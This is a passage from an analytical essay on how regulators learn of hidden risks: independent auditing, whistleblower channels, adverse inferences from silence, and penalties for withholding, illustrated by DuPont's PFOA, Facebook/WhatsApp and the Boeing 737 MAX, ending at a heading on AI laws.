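- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no say over the fee.
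- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading was less likely to attract attention than one far below. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully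 under the new ones, so the improvement seems to have come from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pollution readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

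The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if their work were rechecked. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. The results come from small and medium-sized plants in one Indian state and might not carry over to other industries.

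However, the reform made no statistically significant difference to the number of audits submitted. In each year, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group submitted no audit, although the regulator could close a plant for this. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, while others risked being closed. Independent auditors made the reports more accurate, but the regulator still needed some other way to get a report from every plant.

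### The whistleblower complaint of 2019

Insiders can be a second source when nobody outside an organisation can see what it does. But in US intelligence agencies, the law sends their complaints through officials who may not want Congress to receive them.

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who investigated misconduct across the intelligence agencies. The employee alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a possible opponent in the 2020 election. Atkinson had 14 days by law to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" was credible. If it was, he had to send it to the Director of National Intelligence, who had seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

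Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it on 26 August to Joseph Maguire, the acting director. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department and did not forward it to Congress. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he had no duty to do so because the complaint was not an "urgent concern": a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

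This was a dispute over judgement, much like the disputes over "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading had some support in the text of the law, which limited urgent concerns to certain matters involving intelligence activities. But that reading also let the executive branch decide whether Congress saw a complaint about the President, and Congress could not check the grounds for that decision unless it knew the complaint existed.

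Atkinson disagreed with that reading. On 9 September he wrote to the leaders of the House intelligence committee that he had received a credible complaint and that the acting director had not forwarded it. He did not describe its contents. Four days later the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena for the complaint and announced it. Newspapers soon reported what the complaint was about, and on 25 September the administration gave Congress the complaint. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him the following February.

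The letter revealed little more than the existence of a complaint, but that was enough for the House committee to demand a particular document in 2019, and the administration could not plausibly deny that the document existed. During the Iran-contra affair, committee leaders had only suspicions to put to officials, who denied them. The letter was not the only cause of the disclosure, since journalists and other House committees were already looking into the pressure on Ukraine, but without it Congress might have waited much longer to learn of the complaint.

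Atkinson was less independent than his role suggests. He worked within the executive branch, and Trump removed him in April 2020, telling Congress he no longer had full confidence in him. Congress could make such a source harder to block by having the inspector general send credible complaints to the committees and the director at the same time. Administrations of both parties have resisted giving employees a direct route to Congress, arguing that the President must control who receives classified information. As a compromise, the inspector general could notify the committees as soon as he finds a complaint credible, without disclosing its contents. That would make a letter like Atkinson's routine, and the committees would not have to rely on an inspector general willing to risk his job.

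## Drawing conclusions from silence

A reviewer without a second source can still treat a party's silence as evidence against that party. If this inference works, premise 3 of the argument for circumvention is false, because the reviewer can then learn something from a missing input.

Drawing conclusions from silence does not work under the original dam rule, because operators with low water also send nothing. Silence becomes suspicious only if these operators can easily prove that the water is low and have a reason to do so.

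### How disclosure unravels

Suppose the walls of five dams range from grade 1 (worst) to grade 5 (best). Each owner has an engineer's survey stating the grade, and can show or withhold it but cannot forge it. The inspectorate spends less time on dams it thinks are sound, so every owner wants it to estimate a high grade for their dam.

If nobody shows a survey, the inspectorate can only assume the average grade, which is 3. The owner of the grade 5 dam does better by showing the survey. The other four dams average 2.5, so the owner of the grade 4 dam shows one too. The remaining three average 2, so the owner of the grade 3 dam does the same, and the last two average 1.5, so the owner of the grade 2 dam follows. The inspectorate can then work out the worst dam's grade without seeing its survey. Economists call this *unravelling*.

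The economist Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that drawing conclusions from silence works even against a monopolist whom buyers will never deal with again. He imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They can work this out without past experience of the seller by considering who would gain from such a label.

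Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may hide facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The reviewer knows that the party has the information.
- The party can prove what it discloses at little or no cost, and cannot lie.
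- The party wants to look good, and both sides agree on what looks good.
- The reviewer notices what is missing, draws the inference and acts on it.

Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. He expected this result to fail where disclosure is costly, and told readers to view his policy conclusion "with extreme caution". Most oversight triggers don't meet at least one of the conditions for the result.

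### When the party may know nothing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers might withhold news, such as an earnings forecast, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any news. The model in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows how much difference this doubt makes, and is easy to apply to the dams.

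Suppose a dam's soundness is equally likely to be any number from 0 (about to fail) to 1 (perfect). With probability q, the owner has no survey and cannot prove that none exists. Otherwise the owner has a survey giving the exact value, and shows it only if that value is higher than t, the inspectorate's estimate for a dam whose owner shows no survey.

Two groups of owners are then silent. Those without a survey make up a share q of all owners, and their dams average 1/2. Those hiding a survey make up a share (1 − q)t, and their dams average t/2. The inspectorate's estimate for a silent dam is the weighted average of the two groups:

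[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

An owner exactly at the cut-off does equally well by showing the survey or hiding it, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

and the positive solution is t = √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of owners have no survey, q is 0.25 and t is 1/3, so owners whose surveys show less than a third withhold them. The total share of silent owners is √q, which is half here. The table gives the results for smaller values of q.

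| Owners with no survey (q) | Cut-off (t) | All silent owners | Owners hiding a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Even when only one owner in a hundred has no survey, nine others can withhold theirs, because the inspectorate cannot tell the two groups apart. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt". The doubt also hurts owners who have no survey. At this share (q = 1 per cent), the inspectorate rates every silent dam at 0.09, although a dam without a survey is as likely to be good as bad.

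A duty to measure and keep records is a direct way to reduce q. If every owner must commission a survey each year and keep it for ten years, "we never had one" is no longer an innocent explanation, because an owner without a survey has broken the rule. The inspectorate can then treat a missing survey as severely as a bad one. The duty has to cover measuring as well as reporting, or owners would do better not to commission surveys.

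The table also suggests that such a duty should have few exceptions. When q falls from 25 per cent to 1 per cent, 9 per cent of owners still hide a survey, down from 25 per cent. If the rule excuses broken instruments, lost files and late engineers, an owner with a bad survey will claim one of those excuses.

### Whether people draw the inference

Unravelling also requires the reviewer to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 that was hidden from another, the receiver. The sender could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher. Receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so they could rule out ignorance as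 the reason for silence. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and a receiver who gets no report should guess 1.

Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from each other, and found that how much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react. On average, the senders' expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing reports unless they got repeated feedback.

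The unravelling stops if receivers are even mildly credulous. If they guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. Those numbers average 1.5, so the receivers guess one point too high. Senders have no reason to change what they disclose until receivers change their guess.

Professional reviewers have more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments, and probably more experience. But experience helps only if they find out what was withheld. An inspectorate that never visits dams whose operators report nothing gets no feedback until a dam fails. Visiting a few of these dams at random each year would show inspectors how suspicious to be when an operator doesn't report.

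Smith notes, however, that managers often disclose bad news voluntarily, and cites research finding that they do so more often than the standard models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. Both motives work through premise 4 by making silence worse for them.

### Missing evidence in court

Courts drew conclusions from missing evidence long before economists modelled the practice. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel in a setting and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it. The boy refused the small sum the goldsmith offered, but got back only the empty setting. When he sued, the Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it was not of the finest quality, they should value it as the best jewel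 that would fit the setting.

Lawyers now call this an *adverse inference*. It resembles the scepticism of Milgrom's buyer, and most of the conditions for unravelling held. The jury knew that the jewel existed and that the goldsmith had taken it, and he could have proved its quality by bringing it to court. The socket also limited the inference, because it showed how large the stone could have been.

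Missing records are harder to interpret in modern disputes because companies delete huge numbers of messages for ordinary reasons. US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its present form since 2015, covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. It applies only if the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. But the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may presume this, only after finding that the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the information.

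Before 2015, some federal courts had allowed the inference when a party lost information through mere negligence. The committee that drafted the rule rejected this because carelessly lost information might have helped the side that lost it. In terms of Dye's model, the committee thought q was high, so a missing email was weak evidence of what the email said. The committee also worried that companies were keeping far too much data for fear of sanctions.

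The intent requirement protects careless companies, but it makes the inference hardest to obtain when a guilty party has hidden its intent well. Judges therefore rely on circumstantial evidence. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, Google's chat system deleted many employees' messages after 24 hours unless the employees chose to keep them, and Google did not turn this off for the lawsuit. The judge found that Google had intended to keep the messages out of the case, and told the jury it could infer that they would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but it had plenty of other evidence, so the effect of the instruction is unclear.

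### Substitute facts in anti-dumping cases

Trade authorities use a stricter rule. *Dumping* means exporting a product at less than its normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market. The difference is called the dumping margin, and an importing country may impose a duty to cancel it. To calculate the margin, the authority needs the exporter's sales and cost records, which it requests by questionnaire. The US Commerce Department, which runs these investigations, cannot subpoena a foreign company.

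World Trade Organization (WTO) rules therefore let an authority rely on the "facts available" if a company refuses to provide necessary information or seriously impedes the investigation. These can include figures from the complaint by domestic producers, who want a high duty. Under the agreement, authorities should treat second-hand information with special care and, where practicable, check it against independent sources. The agreement also states that a company that withholds information may end up worse off than if it had cooperated.

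Under US law, Commerce may use substitute facts whenever necessary information is missing, even if nobody is to blame. It may draw an adverse inference, by choosing facts that count against the company, only if the company did not cooperate to the best of its ability. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a company can fail this standard without intending to. It must do the most it can, and carelessness or poor record-keeping is no excuse. Commerce can therefore draw an inference against an exporter that loses its sales records by accident, even where Rule 37(e) would not allow one.

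The choice of substitute determines who stays silent. Suppose Commerce assigns every silent exporter a margin of 60 per cent. An exporter whose true margin is 20 per cent will answer the questionnaire, but one whose true margin is 80 per cent does better by ignoring it. To get the worst offenders to answer, the substitute has to be at least as high as the highest margin any exporter is likely to have. A margin that high will be much too harsh for a small exporter that could not complete a long questionnaire in a foreign language.

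US courts at first tried to balance these aims. In a case about Italian pasta in 2000, the same appeals court said that the rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the company's actual rate, with some increase to deter non-compliance. Since 2015, Congress has allowed Commerce to apply the highest margin from the same proceeding without estimating what the company's margin would have been had it cooperated. This deters silence better, but the resulting duty may bear little relation to the exporter's actual prices.

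### Auditors who cannot finish their work

Auditors respond more mildly to missing information, by withholding approval. If management stops an auditor from checking something, for instance by refusing to let it contact a bank directly, the auditor calls this a *scope limitation*. The auditor first looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap could be material, the auditor can either *qualify* its opinion, approving the accounts except for the part it could not check, or *disclaim* an opinion, declining to give one.

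Whether an auditor who lacks evidence should qualify the opinion or disclaim (give no opinion) depends on how much of the accounts the gap might affect. An auditor who could not count the stock in one warehouse might qualify the opinion, while one who could not confirm most of a company's cash would disclaim. Under US standards, it also matters who caused the gap. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client itself imposes a significant restriction. Under international standards, auditors should consider resigning if the possible effects are serious and widespread.

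A disclaimer works because the company needs the auditor's approval, even though it does not accuse anyone of fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, generally does not accept accounts with a disclaimer or a scope qualification, so a listed company that blocks its auditor cannot meet its filing duties. The company suffers the consequences of the uncertainty, and the auditor does not have to prove what the missing records contained. Some AI developers apply a similar rule to themselves when they add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

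Investors can draw their own conclusions when missing information limits an investigation. In 2019, after press allegations of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to conduct a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether much of the revenue from Wirecard's partner companies existed, partly because it had not received the necessary documents. Wirecard announced that the investigation had found no evidence of manipulated accounts, but its shares fell by about a quarter that day. The company's collapse two months later showed that the investors who sold had drawn the better conclusion.

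### Good reasons to stay silent

Adverse inferences can be unfair because people sometimes have a good reason for not producing evidence, such as a fire or software error that destroyed it. A mistaken inference does little harm if it only leads to an inspection, as with the deeming clause in the rewritten dam rule. But a court that assumes the worst about a lost email and awards damages may never learn that it was wrong, so it should first ask for evidence that the party who lost the email was at fault.

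Trade secrets are a more common explanation. Smith mentions companies that redact terms from contracts they must file publicly. Investors know that the company has the full contract, so they can attribute the gap to fear of competitors but not to ignorance. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled this in 1983 by giving disclosure a fixed cost, c. An owner shows a survey only if the value it reveals, minus c, is higher than the value others assume when an owner stays silent. Suppose every owner has a survey and soundness is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If owners below a cut-off t stay silent, their dams average t/2. An owner at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the owners of the least sound fifth of dams stay silent.

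A confidential channel makes disclosure less risky. In US anti-dumping cases, lawyers for the domestic producers can study an exporter's confidential prices under an order that forbids them to share the figures with their clients. Once a company can disclose safely, the need for secrecy is a much weaker excuse for refusing.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, needs firmer protection against conclusions drawn from silence. If courts let juries infer that a company which keeps its lawyer's advice secret must have received bad advice, companies with good advice would reveal it. Secrecy would then identify the companies with bad advice, and the privilege would still exist in law but protect hardly anyone. Until 2004, if a company accused of deliberate patent infringement did not produce a lawyer's opinion, US courts could infer that the opinion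 was unfavourable or that the company had never asked for one. In *Knorr-Bremse v. Dana*, the federal appeals court for patents ended this practice, partly because it burdened the relationship between lawyer and client.

The right to silence raises the same problem in criminal cases, where a person's liberty is at stake. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the US Supreme Court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that a defendant's refusal to testify suggests guilt. England has allowed some inferences from silence since 1994, but a court may not convict on silence alone. Inferring guilt from silence is also less reliable than it looks, because an innocent suspect may keep quiet out of fear, confusion or a wish to protect someone else.

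This objection is much weaker when the silent party is a company facing a regulator. US companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) the Supreme Court accepted that even an individual's silence may be held against them in civil proceedings. In EU competition cases, companies must answer factual questions and hand over documents, though the Commission cannot force them to admit an infringement. A dam inspectorate could therefore draw conclusions from a missing survey without threatening anyone's right to silence, as long as those conclusions were not used to convict the engineer.

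### Knowing that something is missing

A reviewer who does not realise that information is missing cannot infer anything from its absence. Milgrom pointed out that his result in effect assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman saw a related difficulty with products such as houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer does not know what to ask about. He thought a general duty to disclose known defects might help, but warned that sellers who fear lawsuits disclose enormous amounts of irrelevant material, which can make the important facts harder to find.

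A reviewer with limited time faces a similar problem even when it knows roughly what information exists. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has N pieces of data but the buyer can absorb only k, so the salesman presents the k most favourable. If an inspectorate has time to read only three of a dam's ten test results and lets the owner choose them, it will see the best three. It can conclude that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but it can't tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. It would learn more by choosing three tests itself at random.

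Record-keeping rules can reveal that information is missing. In US lawsuits, a party that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. The other side therefore knows the document exists, even though it cannot read it. Similarly, since 2005 many leading medical journals have refused to publish a drug trial unless its sponsor registered it publicly before enrolling patients. A company can still withhold a disappointing result, but anyone who checks the register can see that a trial took place and has no published outcome.

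The empty socket in *Armory* served the same purpose by letting the boy show the jury where the missing jewel had been. The daily readings in the rewritten dam rule have the same advantage over a notice sent only when the water is high, because a missing reading is noticeable.

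## Duties to report and penalties for silence

Legislatures usually try to make premise 4 false, so that a party no longer loses less by withholding information than by being reviewed. They require the party to report and fine it for silence. Whether a fine works depends on its size, how much the party would lose from the review, and the chance that somebody discovers the withholding.

### How large the penalty must be

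Let R be what a review costs the party, p the chance that someone discovers the withholding, and F the penalty. Assume that discovery also brings on the review. A party that reports pays R for certain. A party that withholds pays R + F with probability p and otherwise nothing, so on average it pays p(R + F). Withholding pays when

p(R + F) < R

and the law deters it only if p is greater than R/(R + F).

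Suppose an inspection would cost a dam operator $50 million, mostly in repairs and unsold electricity, and the fine for sending no notice is $1 million. Then R/(R + F) is 50/51, so the operator does better by reporting only if discovery is more than about 98 per cent likely. An operator who is caught loses $51 million, only $1 million more than one who reported at once. With no fine, the operator does better by withholding whenever there is any chance of escaping discovery.

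The same condition gives the smallest fine that deters, which is R(1 − p)/p. For a $50 million review:

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 98% | $1 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 1% | $4.95 billion |

A fixed fine is also least effective on the parties that most need a review. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent and the fine is $450 million, operators whose inspection would cost less than $50 million will report. Those with the most dangerous walls will still stay silent because they face the largest repair bills.

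These figures leave out any other loss from discovery. If lost customers and lawsuits would cost a caught operator another $200 million, the fine needed at a 10 per cent chance of discovery falls from $450 million to $250 million. But an honest report can also drive customers away, and that loss raises the fine needed because it is part of R.

The condition also assumes that the party is *risk neutral*, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. A cautious operator would pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin, so a smaller fine would deter it. A company close to bankruptcy is harder to deter, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If its assets are worth $100 million, a $450 million fine is no worse for it than a $100 million one.

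The review may not cost the same later. If the wall deteriorates and a late inspection leads to $200 million of repairs, the fine needed at 10 per cent falls to $300 million. Delay can also make silence more profitable. If the silence is discovered five years later and the operator can earn 10 per cent a year on its money until then, the fine needed rises to about $755 million.

Raising the fine may also lower the regulator's chance of finding out, since an operator facing $450 million has more reason to destroy the logbook. The regulator can often achieve more by improving that chance. An increase from 10 to 25 per cent cuts the fine needed to deter silence by two-thirds.

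### Lower sanctions for those who report themselves

Regulators can also reduce the fine for companies that report themselves. Suppose a company has spilled a chemical, the fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The company expects to lose $1 million by keeping quiet. If the regulator reduces the fine to $900,000 for companies that confess, this one will confess, and the expected cost of a spill will be only slightly lower than before.

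In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of detecting the people who report, and those people face a definite sanction instead of an uncertain one.

Leniency helps less when the party fears the review more than the fine. The dam operator whose only problem is high water has broken no rule yet, so the inspectorate has nothing to forgive. It could instead offer a lighter review, for example by letting the plant generate electricity during the inspection. If that cut the cost of an early review to $20 million and a late one still cost $50 million, the fine needed to deter silence at a 10 per cent chance of discovery would fall from $450 million to $150 million.

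The evidence from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is mixed. Since the mid-1990s, its Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. This fits the condition above if those facilities thought they were more likely to be caught. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution, so companies may have disclosed mainly when doing so did them little harm.

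### DuPont and PFOA

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical company to inform EPA immediately if it obtains information suggesting a substantial risk to health or the environment. DuPont had used the chemical PFOA since 1951 in connection with Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. EPA alleged that DuPont violated this requirement for two decades.

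*Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005), a memorandum by EPA's head of enforcement, is the main account of the DuPont case. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it understood that PFOA in the tap water of nearby homes exceeded the company's own exposure guideline. In 1997, under the plant's waste permit, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont sent some, but not the 1981 results.

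EPA learned of them on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents in a class action over contaminated drinking water. He was a second source that DuPont did not control, but he had needed a lawsuit to get the documents.

The law set a maximum fine for each day of silence, so in principle the penalty grew as the silence continued. For the 1981 results alone, the maximum was $183.8 million. Nakayama explains that EPA did not expect to collect this much because a judge could have reduced it in two ways. If the judge decided that the silence had not "directly disrupted" EPA's work, the agency's own penalty policy would have divided the sum by 30, leaving $6.1 million. The judge might instead have counted only the five years before the complaint, which would have cut the sum to $16.6 million. This five-year limit is especially awkward because a company could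 then reduce its potential fine by keeping a secret for longer.

EPA (2005) announced on 14 December that, under a settlement, DuPont would pay $10.25 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history, and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, and DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

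If DuPont had thought discovery 50 per cent likely, a $10.25 million penalty would have deterred it only if an earlier review would have cost it less than $10.25 million. The delay reduced the penalty's value further, since $3.2 million set aside in 1981 at 5 per cent interest would have paid it. EPA judged that DuPont's economic benefit from the violations was much less than the penalty, but its method was designed for reporting duties and probably did not count what DuPont might have lost if EPA had restricted PFOA in the 1980s.

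The lawsuits cost far more than the fine. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 injury claims. The payments compensated people for exposure to PFOA and were not a penalty for withholding information from EPA. But a company deciding whether to withhold such data should include them in the potential cost, because an early report might have shortened the exposure and discovery helps people sue.

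The case also shows a weakness of amnesties. In 1991 EPA invited companies to audit their old files and settle past failures to report under section 8(e). Several companies paid $1 million, the most EPA had collected under that section until then. DuPont joined and settled in 1996, but EPA still did not receive the 1981 results. The programme hampered the later case, because DuPont argued that EPA had waived penalties for reports about environmental contamination. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents, and EPA limited its penalty claim over the drinking water.

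Nakayama reports a significant increase in risk information from industry after EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. He gives no figures, and publicity about PFOA might have caused the increase. Even after paying the record penalty, DuPont settled again in 2010, for $3.3 million, over a failure to report possible health risks from its chemicals, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

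### Facebook and WhatsApp

The European Commission fined Facebook for misleading statements, which are a form of falsifying rather than withholding, but the same calculation applies. In August 2014 Facebook asked the Commission to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. It told the Commission twice, in the notification form and in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The Commission cleared the deal that October. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

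The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) states that matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. The Commission found the breach at least negligent. It could fine a company up to 1 per cent of turnover for misleading information, compared with up to 10 per cent for completing a merger without clearance. It lowered the fine because Facebook acknowledged the infringement and gave up some procedural rights.

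The clearance stood because the Commission had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible, and had still found no competition problem.

The takeover was worth $19 billion when the Commission cleared it, as Rappler reported, so the fine came to about 0.6 per cent of the price. The fine looks trivial by that measure, but it should be compared with what Facebook would have lost by being candid. If the Commission would have approved the deal anyway, candour would perhaps have led to some extra questions and a few weeks' delay, and €110 million is a lot to pay to avoid that. Facebook was also likely to be found out, because it could not openly use the matching without revealing that it existed.

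However, Facebook could not have been sure of approval in 2014. A truthful answer might have led to an in-depth investigation or conditions on how it used the data, and a company that feared losing the deal would have valued silence at much more than €110 million. Deterrence depends on what the company expects when it fills in the form, so it is only partly reassuring that a truthful answer would not have changed the result.

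### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing marketed the 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, as an update that would need little extra pilot training. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided what training pilots needed believed MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but Boeing had extended the software's use to low-speed flight.

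In the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. The group therefore based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. According to PubKGroup, the FAA group learned during the crash investigations what Boeing had withheld.

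In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing would pay just over $2.5 billion, which AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. According to the agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing received no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not come forward in time.

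The US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out the next five years of the case. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge, and Boeing promised to pay a second penalty of $243.6 million, provide another $444.5 million for the families and spend $455 million on compliance and safety.

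O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025 after concluding that he had no authority to refuse. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) quotes him as writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had argued a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May, so Boeing has no conviction. In 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former Boeing technical pilot and the only individual prosecutors charged.

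The two penalties together came to $487.2 million, the legal maximum. That is twice Boeing's gain, which prosecutors measured as the money it saved by avoiding simulator training. If that saving is R, then F is 2R, and the condition holds only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Below that chance, a penalty capped at twice the gain is too low.

Boeing's other losses were much greater than the fine. In January 2020 it estimated the cost of the MAX crisis at $18.6 billion. If that is added to the fine, a chance of discovery of about 1.3 per cent would be enough for deterrence. Most of this loss came from the crashes and the grounding of the fleet, so it counts only if telling the FAA would have prevented them. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that telling the FAA would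 have led to training that prevented both crashes. He is an advocate for one side, but in 2022 O'Connor found that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the victims.

A company that weighed these figures would probably have told the FAA. However, the condition treats a company as one person, and prosecutors attributed the concealment to specific individuals. An employee who wants to meet a training target this year does not pay $18.6 billion if an aircraft crashes two years later. He may also ignore the possibility of a crash because he thinks it so unlikely. If only a disaster would expose the secret, p is no higher than the chance of that disaster.

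The 2025 agreement is meant to close this gap. Boeing must promptly report any evidence of fraud against a government agency or an airline customer. At the end of the term, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has met its disclosure duties. If they know it has not, they could be prosecuted personally for making a false statement to the government. But an executive can sign honestly if nobody has told him about the problem.

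### A duty to test as well as to tell

Section 8(e) applies to information that a company "obtains". If DuPont had never studied its pregnant workers, it would have had no results to report and no penalty for withholding them. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers only companies that already suspect the answer and avoid confirming it, so a heavy penalty for silence may discourage companies without such suspicions from investigating.

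Suppose a company thinks a test has a 20 per cent chance of finding a problem that would trigger a $50 million review. If the fine for hiding a bad result is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the company would hide it. Hiding it would cost $5.1 million on average, which is a 10 per cent chance of paying for both the review and the fine. Before testing, the company therefore expects to lose about $1 million by running the test. If the fine were above $450 million, the company would report a bad result, and its expected loss from testing would rise to $10 million. A company that valued the test at $3 million would run it under the smaller fine and skip it under the larger one.

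Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell make a similar argument in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They accept that mandatory disclosure is better once a company has the information, but show that a company allowed to hide bad results may gather more information. Under the weak fine, the company at least learns of the problem and might fix it.

The best response is to require the test too. Skipping it then carries its own penalty, and a missing test is as easy to notice as a missing daily reading from a dam. Because discovery is almost certain, even the $1 million fine from the first example can be enough, provided the regulator then carries out the review. The laboratory can send its results directly to the regulator, as a bank replies directly to an auditor.

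EPA obtained something like this from DuPont in 2005. Of the $6.25 million for projects, $5 million paid for independent laboratories to study whether nine of the company's products break down into PFOA. An outside panel would advise on the work, and the public could nominate its members.

Regulators have to decide which tests to require, though, and they often know less about a product than its maker does. A regulator listing mandatory tests in 1981 might well not have thought of measuring PFOA in newborn babies. Companies will sometimes find dangers that no rule told them to look for, so mandatory testing cannot replace the duty to report.

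## What starts a review under AI laws

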